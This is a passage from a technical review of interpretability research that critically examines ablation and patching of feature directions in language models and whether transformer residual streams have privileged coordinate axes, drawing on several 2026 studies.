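The final vector shows where such an excess can come from. Suppose w contains the head's weights for the difference between two answers, and Δ is the difference between two texts' vectors. Ignoring normalisation, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the logit difference by

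(w·d)(d·Δ)

The first factor measures how strongly the head responds to d, and the second measures how much the texts differ along d. The product is largest when d lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between w and Δ is θ, this direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole vector, or 1.5 times at 60 degrees.

A search that rewards large effects tends towards this halfway direction, even if another direction matches the feature better. Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS on the final vector for the template reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, and found a direction with about three times the effect of the whole vector. When they trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect instead of maximising the direction's own, the two effects were close across fourteen models.

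The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence that DAS has isolated sentiment. But the sentiment result doesn't depend entirely on DAS. In Pythia-1.4B, the direction found by k-means, which uses neither labels nor the model's answers, changed the template answers by 67.2%, compared with 0.4% for a random direction. On SST, the k-means direction changed the answers by 22.1%, compared with 47.0% for DAS.

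### Information that survives a removal

Removing a direction can cause a classifier to make errors without deleting the information it needs. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested this using information about which language a text is in. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same maths problems in eleven languages. They used the average vector for each language to calculate ten directions that distinguish the languages, then removed all ten from the vectors of a separate set of problems.

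They then used two linear classifiers to identify the language. They trained the *frozen* classifier on the original vectors and the *retrained* one on the vectors after the removal. As controls, they removed ten random directions and the ten directions with the most variance, found without language labels. The table shows accuracy in percent at one middle layer of each model; guessing would give about 9%.

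| Model | Frozen: language directions removed | Frozen: high-variance directions removed | Frozen: random directions removed | Retrained: language directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |

The frozen classifier lost most of its accuracy in three of the four models, and at some other layers its accuracy fell close to chance. The retrained classifier was at least 99.7% accurate at every layer and setting. The vectors still contained enough information to identify the language, but in directions that the frozen classifier did not use effectively.

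A model's later layers, like the frozen classifier, keep the weights they learned before the direction was removed. The fall to 62% on film reviews therefore doesn't show that the removal deleted all the information about sentiment. A new classifier trained on the same vectors might still find it.

The high-variance directions did about as much damage as the language directions, so damage alone doesn't show that a direction is specific to language. The two sets overlap, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear. In R1-Distill, the high-variance directions accounted for 26.5% of the change in a vector when a problem was translated, slightly more than the 24.0% for the language directions. Still, a comparison with random directions would have made the language directions look much more distinctive than they are. The SST test has no control with similarly high variance.

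Punglia and colleagues measured these accuracies without passing the changed vectors on to later layers, so the results don't show which information the model uses. In a separate experiment, they changed the vectors only while Qwen2.5 was reading the prompt, weakening the language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them in the last ones. The most accurate version raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but it lowered the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%.

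The improvement in accuracy after removing the language directions may come from answering in a language in which the model is better at maths. Replacing the prompt's worked examples and answer cue with Chinese ones raised accuracy by 3.4 points without any removal, and almost all the answers were then in the wrong language. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not establish that the language directions had been interfering with the model's reasoning.

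### Why removing 15 directions can hurt more than removing 128

Removing more directions doesn't always do more harm. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues studied Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026). They gave the model labelled images from three classes with made-up names, then asked it to classify a new image. In layer 16, they learned 128 directions along which images of the same class are similar, and ranked them by importance. They then removed some or all of these directions from every token's vector. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

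| Example images per class | Accuracy before removal | Top 15 removed | All 128 removed | Only the other 113 removed | 128 random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | −7.1 | −13.3 | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 77.2% | −10.8 | −11.3 | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 82.4% | −12.9 | −11.4 | +1.6 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 84.2% | −12.0 | −11.7 | +1.4 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 85.4% | −10.6 | −9.7 | +0.5 | −2.2 |

With three to five examples per class, removing the top 15 directions reduced accuracy more than removing all 128. The paper's text also includes two examples per class in this claim, but its figures show the opposite for that case. With three examples, removing the other 113 directions improved accuracy by 1.6 points. Adding this gain to the loss from removing the top 15 gives a net loss of 11.3 points, almost exactly the loss from removing all 128. The other directions seem to work slightly against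 the top 15, which fits the rule that parts can have opposing effects.

These differences are small, however. De Senneville and colleagues generally used 1,000 tasks for the three-example setting, each with one image to classify, so a difference of 1.5 points is 15 answers. The differences with four and five examples are even smaller. The result suggests that the last 113 directions add little to the damage, but it is weaker evidence that they oppose the top 15.

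With one example per class, the model was already close to the one-in-three accuracy of guessing, and removing all 128 directions lowered accuracy to 21.1%. Losing information about the image cannot by itself explain a score so far below guessing, so the removal must also have made the model favour wrong labels or words that weren't labels.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can partly make up for a removal. Suppose one component adds 3 to the logit for the right answer, and a later component adds nothing while the first is working. If an experimenter removes the first component and the later one then adds 2, the logit falls by only 1. Measuring the first component's contribution by this drop would give 1, although it normally contributes 3.

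In large language models, components that are normally inactive can become active when an earlier component is missing. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) for evidence of this backup behaviour.

De Senneville and colleagues also tried removing directions only at the colon before the label, the token from which the model predicts the class. With three examples per class, removing the top 15 directions there lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 12.9 when they removed them from every token. They suggest that later layers may copy the signal back from other text tokens.

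Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every token and in every layer, so later layers could not restore it from another token. But those layers could still compensate by using sentiment information in other directions, so the fall to 62% may understate how much the model normally uses the removed direction.

### Removal at the last layer

No layer can compensate for a removal from the final vector, because only the head follows. If the head is a single linear layer with weights w and constant b, removing u changes the logit to

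w·h′ + b = w·h + b − (h·u)(w·u)

In the three-coordinate example used earlier, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and the logit is 1.8. For u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h·u = 0.4 and w·u = 1.3. Removing u therefore lowers the logit by 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, to 1.28. The removal has no other effect, because the head's weights stay the same and no later component can change the result.

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that language models usually normalise the final vector before the output layer, so removing a direction before that step can rescale the remaining coordinates. BERT's pooler, another fixed step, can also change the size of the effect. Neither step can bring in information from another token or activate a backup component. Removing the direction from the vector that the head receives avoids both problems.

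A large effect at this point can be trivial, though, because a linear two-class head always classifies with a single direction, that of w. Removing it leaves a logit of b for every text, so the model always gives the same answer. This happens in any such model, so it doesn't show that the network represents the class in an unusually simple way.

### Evidence that a direction causes a decision

To show that a direction affects a model's answers, an experimenter should fix the direction before testing it on new texts. Removing the direction should lower accuracy, and replacing its value with one from a text of the opposite class should reverse the answer. The sentiment direction partly passes both tests, but swapping its value in one layer reversed the answer for only 53.5% of SST pairs.

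Removing the direction should also have larger effects than removing other directions with similar variance that don't separate the classes. If the direction came from a search for large effects, the experimenter should run the same search with shuffled labels.

Another comparison is to patch the whole vector at the same place. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole vector, the excess may come from how the experimenter found the direction. Removing the part of the direction that later layers don't use can then show whether the effect depends on a normally inactive pathway. Tracing which components produce the value along the direction and which ones use it gives even stronger evidence. Tigges and colleagues began to do this with the nine attention heads in GPT-2.

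To show that the direction represents the class and not a correlated feature, the experimenter needs texts in which the two don't occur together. Measuring other outputs, such as the language of the answer in Punglia and colleagues' experiment, also helps, because removing the direction may change the decision only by disrupting something else.

These tests could show that a direction is one cause of the model's decisions on the kinds of text tested, but showing that it is the only cause requires evidence that no other route contributes. For a fine-tuned classifier, the test used on GPT-2's largest outlier could provide that evidence. The test keeps the original head and replaces the direction's value in the final vector with its average. If accuracy fell to chance, the head would have no other effective route to the answer.

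## Comparing the model's own axes with rotated ones

An experimenter can remove or patch any direction, so the tests on the sentiment direction don't show whether single coordinates deserve special attention. In most transformers, the architecture gives little reason to think they do. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through one weight matrix, W, and adds its output back through another, V. Suppose someone rotates the stream with a matrix R, so that h becomes Rh, and also changes every W to WRᵀ and every V to RV. Since RᵀR leaves a vector unchanged, the layer receives

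WRᵀRh = Wh

and its output arrives in the stream already rotated. The model makes the same predictions with either set of axes. (Layers usually normalise the vector first and multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, but W can absorb those scales.)

Early evidence from image networks also suggested that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that had the highest values along a random direction in the same layer. The images in each set seemed to share a recognisable feature. But they judged this by eye, and only from the images with the highest values. If a layer places similar images close together, the images with the highest values along almost any direction will resemble one another. According to Nalagatla's *Bag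 of Dims*, later research on visualising features found single units interpretable more often than random directions, but reported that the question was contested.

### Heavy tails and the Adam optimizer

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for a statistical trace of special axes. They used *kurtosis*, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

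kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / variance²

Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. A random rotation turns each coordinate of a vector into a weighted sum of all the original coordinates, and such sums are usually close to normal. The rotated coordinates should therefore have a kurtosis near 3. For example, if 767 of a vector's coordinates are 1 or −1 and the last one is 30, the kurtosis is about 220, and a random rotation brings it down to about 3.

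Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found kurtosis well above 3 in trained transformers, so their own axes must differ from randomly rotated ones. But a single outlier dimension can produce high kurtosis, whatever it represents, as the example shows.

They suspected that the Adam optimizer was the cause. Plain gradient descent moves the weights straight down the slope of the loss, and rotating the axes doesn't change that path. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which makes its path depend on the axes. For example, if the downhill direction is (3, 1), plain gradient descent follows it, but Adam's first step is equally large in both coordinates and moves along (1, 1). If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, Adam's first step would instead move along (1, 0) in the original coordinates.

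Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this explanation in an online post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained language models with Adam and with plain stochastic gradient descent. The high kurtosis appeared only with Adam, so Adam is a likely cause of the unusual axes.

Transformers don't seem to need special axes in their residual stream to perform well, though. According to Brown and colleagues, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also showed that transformers can learn representations there that don't depend on the choice of axes.

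### Do separately trained networks share a basis?

A network could have special axes that differ from one training run to the next. Brown and colleagues had found that retraining could not repair rotated layers, and they also compared image classifiers trained from different random weights. Neurons have no fixed order, so neuron 5 in one network might have the same function as neuron 40 in another. The researchers therefore paired the neurons one-to-one to get the highest total covariance. The resulting score would be near 1 if one network were a reordered copy of the other.

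The score stayed far below 1, and making a 20-layer network up to 32 times as wide hardly changed it. Except among the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones did.

Earlier researchers had taken another test as evidence that two networks share the same neurons. They reordered one network's neurons to match the other's, then averaged the two sets of weights. In wide networks, the averaged network still classified well. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wide networks without reordering, and even when one of the two networks has random weights. Wide networks tolerate noise better, so successful averaging is weak evidence of shared neurons.

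These image networks therefore need axes that suit their activation functions, but many different sets of axes work. The neurons of two networks matched much better when the networks shared a starting point. Copying the first two blocks from one trained network into another and training only the rest from new random weights was enough to raise the score significantly.

Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, but didn't check whether the neurons of two trained networks match better than randomly rotated axes would. Two networks could share very little of their basis and still share more than they would by chance.

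### Twelve language models and their rotations

De Varda and colleagues made this comparison in twelve language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families. (Mamba is not a transformer.) They averaged the residual stream's vectors after each block over the tokens of a text. They left out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because their vectors were often far longer than the others and inflated the results.

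Their *matching score* measures how well single coordinates correspond to a set of targets, such as the units of another model:

1. For each target, find the coordinate whose values correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on training texts.
2. Keep that pairing and measure the correlation on new texts.
3. Average the correlations over all targets.

They calculated this score for the native coordinates and for ten random rotations. They repeated the pairing after every rotation so that the rotated axes had the same chance of being matched well. They also used gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score.

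For the first kind of target, they used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all twelve pairs. Native axes therefore score reliably higher than random ones, but about 92% of the agreement remains after rotation.

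The two versions of Pythia-160M matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for other pairs. Sharing an architecture and training data seems to make two models' representations more alike overall without making their axes much more alike.

The second kind of target came from brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Each target was the response of one voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, in regions that process language. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, losses of 17% and 27%. All these correlations are low, partly because the scans are noisy. Even among the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. The second result became marginal when the researchers paired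 coordinates by signed correlation, which they attribute to an artefact in the largest GPT-2.

The third kind of target was linguistic features that people can name. The next table gives the native score minus the rotated score for all three kinds of target, with the number of positive differences out of twelve in brackets.

| Target | Average over layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other models | 0.021 (12) | 0.020 (12) |
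| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 (12) | 0.011 (10) |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 (12) | 0.009 (10) |
| Whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 (11) | 0.084 (12) |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 (12) | 0.027 (10) |
| Whether a category fits a word (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 (10) | 0.023 (9) |
| How strongly a word relates to sight, hearing and other senses | 0.054 (11) | 0.042 (11) |
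| How pleasant, exciting and controllable a word's meaning is | 0.032 (9) | 0.033 (9) |

Every average is positive, and the last layer, the most relevant for classification, looks much like the others. On the ratings in the last row, which are the closest to sentiment, the native axes did better in only nine of the twelve models.

The optimal rotation beat the native axes in every model and for every target. The brain results allow a rough comparison of random, native and optimally rotated axes, because de Varda and colleagues repeated that analysis with all voxels in the language regions. In the first experiment, random axes scored 0.037, native axes 0.044 and the optimal rotation 0.057. In the second, the scores were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the native axes scored about 35% of the way from random to optimal. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes fell further below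 the optimum for the other two kinds of target.

An optimal rotation is a demanding standard, though, because for a yes-or-no feature it only has to turn one axis towards the direction that best separates the two answers. This is close to comparing a single coordinate with a linear classifier that uses all of them. A single rotation also did almost as well on all the linguistic features together as separate rotations did on each. This is less surprising given that the features amount to 23 target variables and even the narrowest models have 768 axes to assign to them.

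By the definitions used here, the matches with other models are evidence of a privileged basis. The matches with linguistic features suggest that some axes are also slightly more meaningful than random ones. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", which fits both results.

### Sparser readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear readouts for the linguistic features and measured the kurtosis of their weights across coordinates. High kurtosis means that a few coordinates have much larger weights than the rest. They first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, so that coordinates with unusually large or small values could not distort the comparison. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis on the native axes than on rotated ones.

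They conclude that a model reads each feature from a small subset of units. That goes beyond the evidence. They fitted these readouts themselves, so the weights don't show what the model's later layers use. High kurtosis also doesn't mean that the coordinates with small weights can be dropped. If 760 weights are 1 or −1 and eight are 10 or −10, the kurtosis is about 25, but the 760 small weights still make up almost half of the total squared weight. A test that keeps only those eight coordinates would show whether they are enough.

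De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training to find out when the special axes appear. The models came in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and the two in each pair differed only in random seed and data order. Before training, the advantage of native over rotated axes averaged 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end it averaged 0.014 and had grown in every size. The architecture may therefore contribute a little, but training produces most of the effect.

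The largest increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. The extreme coordinates that McClendon and colleagues tracked in Pythia-410M formed much earlier, so the later growth probably involves other coordinates too.

The advantage grew even while the overall match between models got worse. In all but the smallest models, the matching score peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. This resembles Brown and colleagues' finding that training can make two networks' neurons less alike. The two papers are compatible because separately trained networks settle on largely different axes, but those axes still match slightly better than random ones would.

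### A theory that excludes the residual stream

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for networks to develop the same special axes, but it doesn't apply to the residual stream. In the paper, layers from two networks are *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's vectors into the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

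Their first theorem shows that weak alignment in two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one, as long as the task uses that layer's units. For example, a ReLU acting on coordinate z₁ bends the layer's output where z₁ = 0. If the second network's axes were at 45 degrees to the first's, its output would bend where z₁ + z₂ = 0 instead. No linear map can move or remove a bend, so the next layers of the two networks could not be weakly aligned.

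The theorem also shows that at least m/d of a layer's units must have a match, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of units whose nonlinear effect the task requires. If a task requires 2,000 of a layer's 3,072 units, at least 65% of the layer's units must have a match. Harder tasks require more units, so they fix more of the axes.

A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. If two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at the end, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, apart from rare exceptions. Both theorems have versions that tolerate small errors, but Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the constants in them, so these versions give no numerical prediction for a real model.

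In a transformer, the theory fixes the attention heads and the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, but not the coordinates inside each head. It predicts weak alignment but no special axes in the residual stream, where no activation function acts on single coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi therefore argue that tests on residual coordinates miss the special axes, and they use this to explain a negative result that other researchers reported for vision transformers.

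De Varda and colleagues found a small effect there. This contradicts the expectation that such tests will find nothing. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe what a task requires of a network but not what an optimizer adds. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam acts on the weights through which feed-forward units write to the stream. If a coordinate received most of its input from a few of these units, it could respond most strongly to the same inputs as they do. They haven't tested this. One test would be whether the coordinates with the best matches in other models also receive input from the fewest units.

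### Reading features from signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes a stronger claim for the residual stream's own axes. Nalagatla argues that the sign of each coordinate carries content, its size carries confidence, and a feature is a set of coordinates with a typical pattern of signs. To test individual coordinates, Nalagatla ran each token in the vocabulary through the model in isolation and chose 50 example tokens for each of 175 categories, such as animals. Each coordinate was then scored by how well its sign separates a category from the rest of the vocabulary. If a coordinate is positive for 80% of animal tokens and 40% of all others, its score is (1 + 0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.70. A score of 0.5 means the coordinate's sign carries no information about the category.

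Across four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the best single coordinate for a category scored 0.77 to 0.84 on average. Counting how many of the higher-scoring coordinates had the expected sign raised the score to between 0.975 and 0.993. Nalagatla also replaced every number in the final vector with 1 or −1, and the model's original top prediction was still among the five highest-scoring tokens for 60% to 93% of prompts.

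The main controls were shuffled signs, random sets of example tokens and untrained models. They show that the signs contain information and that this information comes from training, but they don't compare the model's own axes with others. The main text reports no test on rotated vectors.

Mathematically, a rotated basis should give good results too. If the angle between two vectors is θ degrees, a random axis gives them the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180. On average, they agree on two thirds of the axes at 60 degrees and on half at 90 degrees. Counting agreements over thousands of random axes therefore gives a good estimate of how similar two vectors are. Replacing numbers with their signs should also work after rotation, because the coordinates of a randomly rotated vector are roughly normally distributed, which gives the vector of their signs a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with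 the rotated vector.

Nalagatla also trained linear classifiers on these categories and found that they improved the score by only 0.018. In 99.9% of cases, a coordinate's weight had the same sign as its association with the category. The paper describes such weights as "axis-aligned", but weights spread over hundreds of coordinates define a direction that is not aligned with any single axis.

The causal experiment supports the same conclusion. Nalagatla flipped the signs of a category's coordinates at a late layer while the model generated text. In Qwen 3.5-4B, this lowered the logits of the category's tokens by 10 to 14. Flipping one coordinate or a small subset did nothing, and the effect appeared only after roughly 200 to 500 flips. The model's output clearly depends on the pattern as a whole, but a direction spread over many coordinates would produce the same result.

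One control forced the same coordinates to their expected signs and had almost no effect. Most already had those signs, so the vector barely changed, and the result is weaker evidence than Nalagatla suggests that the sign matters and not the size. Flipping an equal number of random coordinates is a better control, and it also had almost no effect.

Nalagatla claims only that the native basis is good enough for reading features, not that it is unique or the best. The evidence supports this claim, but the claim could be true even if the axes were arbitrary.

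### Special directions in place of special coordinates

Two other papers from 2026 find structure around the output layer. One of them, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), uses "axis" to mean the direction along which the output layer scores a token, not a coordinate of the residual stream. Oskin trained nine models of the same size and type as the smallest GPT-2, five of which were usable. In every layer of those five, attention added its output at an angle of 75 to 96 degrees to the final prediction.

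Angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence on their own, because two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Oskin therefore tested the effect of rotating the vectors that attention mixes. Rotating them 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as rotating them 10 degrees at random. When he kept the rotations but stopped attention from mixing information between tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. He concludes that keeping these vectors away from the output directions prevents the mixing from blurring the predictions of different tokens.

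The random rotation is a good control because it has the same size and acts in the same place. But changing the model's axes rotates the output directions along with everything else, so the result doesn't depend on the native coordinates.

Oskin's claims suggest that the model doesn't need those particular coordinates. He inserted fixed rotations partway through the network and reports that 25 training runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He also compared two ordinary models trained from different seeds. After aligning them by their output directions, he found that the directions they use for concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated ones. He calls the choice of axes free. De Varda and colleagues' small effect is compatible with this, because training can leave a trace in one set of axes even if another set would have worked just as well.

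Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, Guda removed from the vector the *prediction direction*, along which the output layer scores the model's most likely next token. Guda then used principal component analysis to divide the rest into a first group of directions with the most variance between prompts, a second group with the next most, and a large remainder.

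For prompts with a one-token answer, the prediction direction and the first two groups together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, even in the widest models. Disturbing the first group changed the generated text immediately, while disturbing the second usually changed it only several tokens later.

After the first step, Guda's method orders directions by variance and doesn't measure how close they are to the prediction direction, although Guda describes these groups as ordered by closeness to the prediction. The method also limits the first group to between 2 and 12 directions, which may account for some of the narrowness. As with Oskin's output directions, rotating the whole model would rotate all the groups with it and leave the results unchanged. Guda calls the prediction direction "privileged", but in a different sense that doesn't support treating single coordinates as special.

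### Implications for fine-tuned classifiers

None of these 2026 papers studies a fine-tuned text classifier, so any conclusion about one is an inference. The effect De Varda and colleagues found seems far too small to explain how well single coordinates classify text in BERT. If two classes are equally common and their values on a coordinate are normally distributed with equal spread, a correlation of 0.30 with the class corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%. An increase of 0.04 in the correlation, roughly the advantage they found for linguistic features, adds less than two percentage points. Under the same assumptions, the best IMDB coordinate in fine-tuned BERT, with an accuracy of 93.7%, would have a correlation of about 0.84.

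Most of that strength must come from fine-tuning, which can improve the best coordinate in any basis by moving the classes apart. In the one-direction model described earlier, random axes also produce a single coordinate that separates the classes nearly perfectly. So the BERT results don't require special axes, although fine-tuned BERT may have them.

There is more reason to expect privileged axes in BERT than in most of the models in these experiments, because BERT's LayerNorm acts on the residual stream itself. In models that normalise only a copy of the stream before each layer, the next weight matrix can absorb LayerNorm's learned scales. In BERT, the scaled vector also continues along the stream, so rotating the stream generally changes what the model computes. In models whose pooler applies a tanh, that function also depends on the axes.

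Contravariance theory still guarantees little for an easy task. A single pooler unit could be enough to separate two classes, so if the theorem's minimum held for tanh, it would guarantee a match for only one of the 768 units.

Fine-tuning with Adam could also strengthen the axes left by pre-training. But fine-tuning usually takes only a few thousand steps, and most of the growth in Pythia came after step 30,000. Training on class labels might change the axes faster, but none of the experiments measured this.

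Agreement between fine-tuning runs also needs careful interpretation, because runs that start from the same pre-trained model already share their axes, much like Brown and colleagues' networks with shared early blocks. If the same coordinate predicts the class with every fine-tuning seed, as some outlier dimensions seem to, it may have had an advantage before fine-tuning began. Agreement between models pre-trained from different seeds would be stronger evidence, if coordinates were paired by their responses instead of their positions.

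Guda's results probably don't carry over to Matton and de Oliveira's fine-tuned classifiers, where the directions with the most variance separated the classes almost perfectly. In the models Guda studied, the prediction direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions with the most variance.

Nalagatla's paper comes closest to testing the effect of classification training. It applies the sign method to two image transformers with the same architecture, one trained on labelled images and one without labels. For cats, 48 of the 768 coordinates scored above 0.70 in the first model and 26 in the second. For dogs, the numbers were eight and zero. Some categories had only 11 to 13 images, so the best of 768 coordinates could score above 0.70 by chance, but this is less likely for dogs, which had 118. Training on labels seems to make single coordinates better predictors. But without a rotated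 control, the reason could simply be that the classes are further apart in the model trained on labels.

A direct test would measure the advantage of native over rotated axes in the same language model before and after fine-tuning, using the class label as the target. Fine-tuning one copy with Adam and another with plain gradient descent, to the same accuracy, would help separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the task. The optimizer would be the more likely cause if the advantage grew only with Adam, and the task or BERT's coordinate-wise operations would be more likely if it grew by the same amount in both copies.
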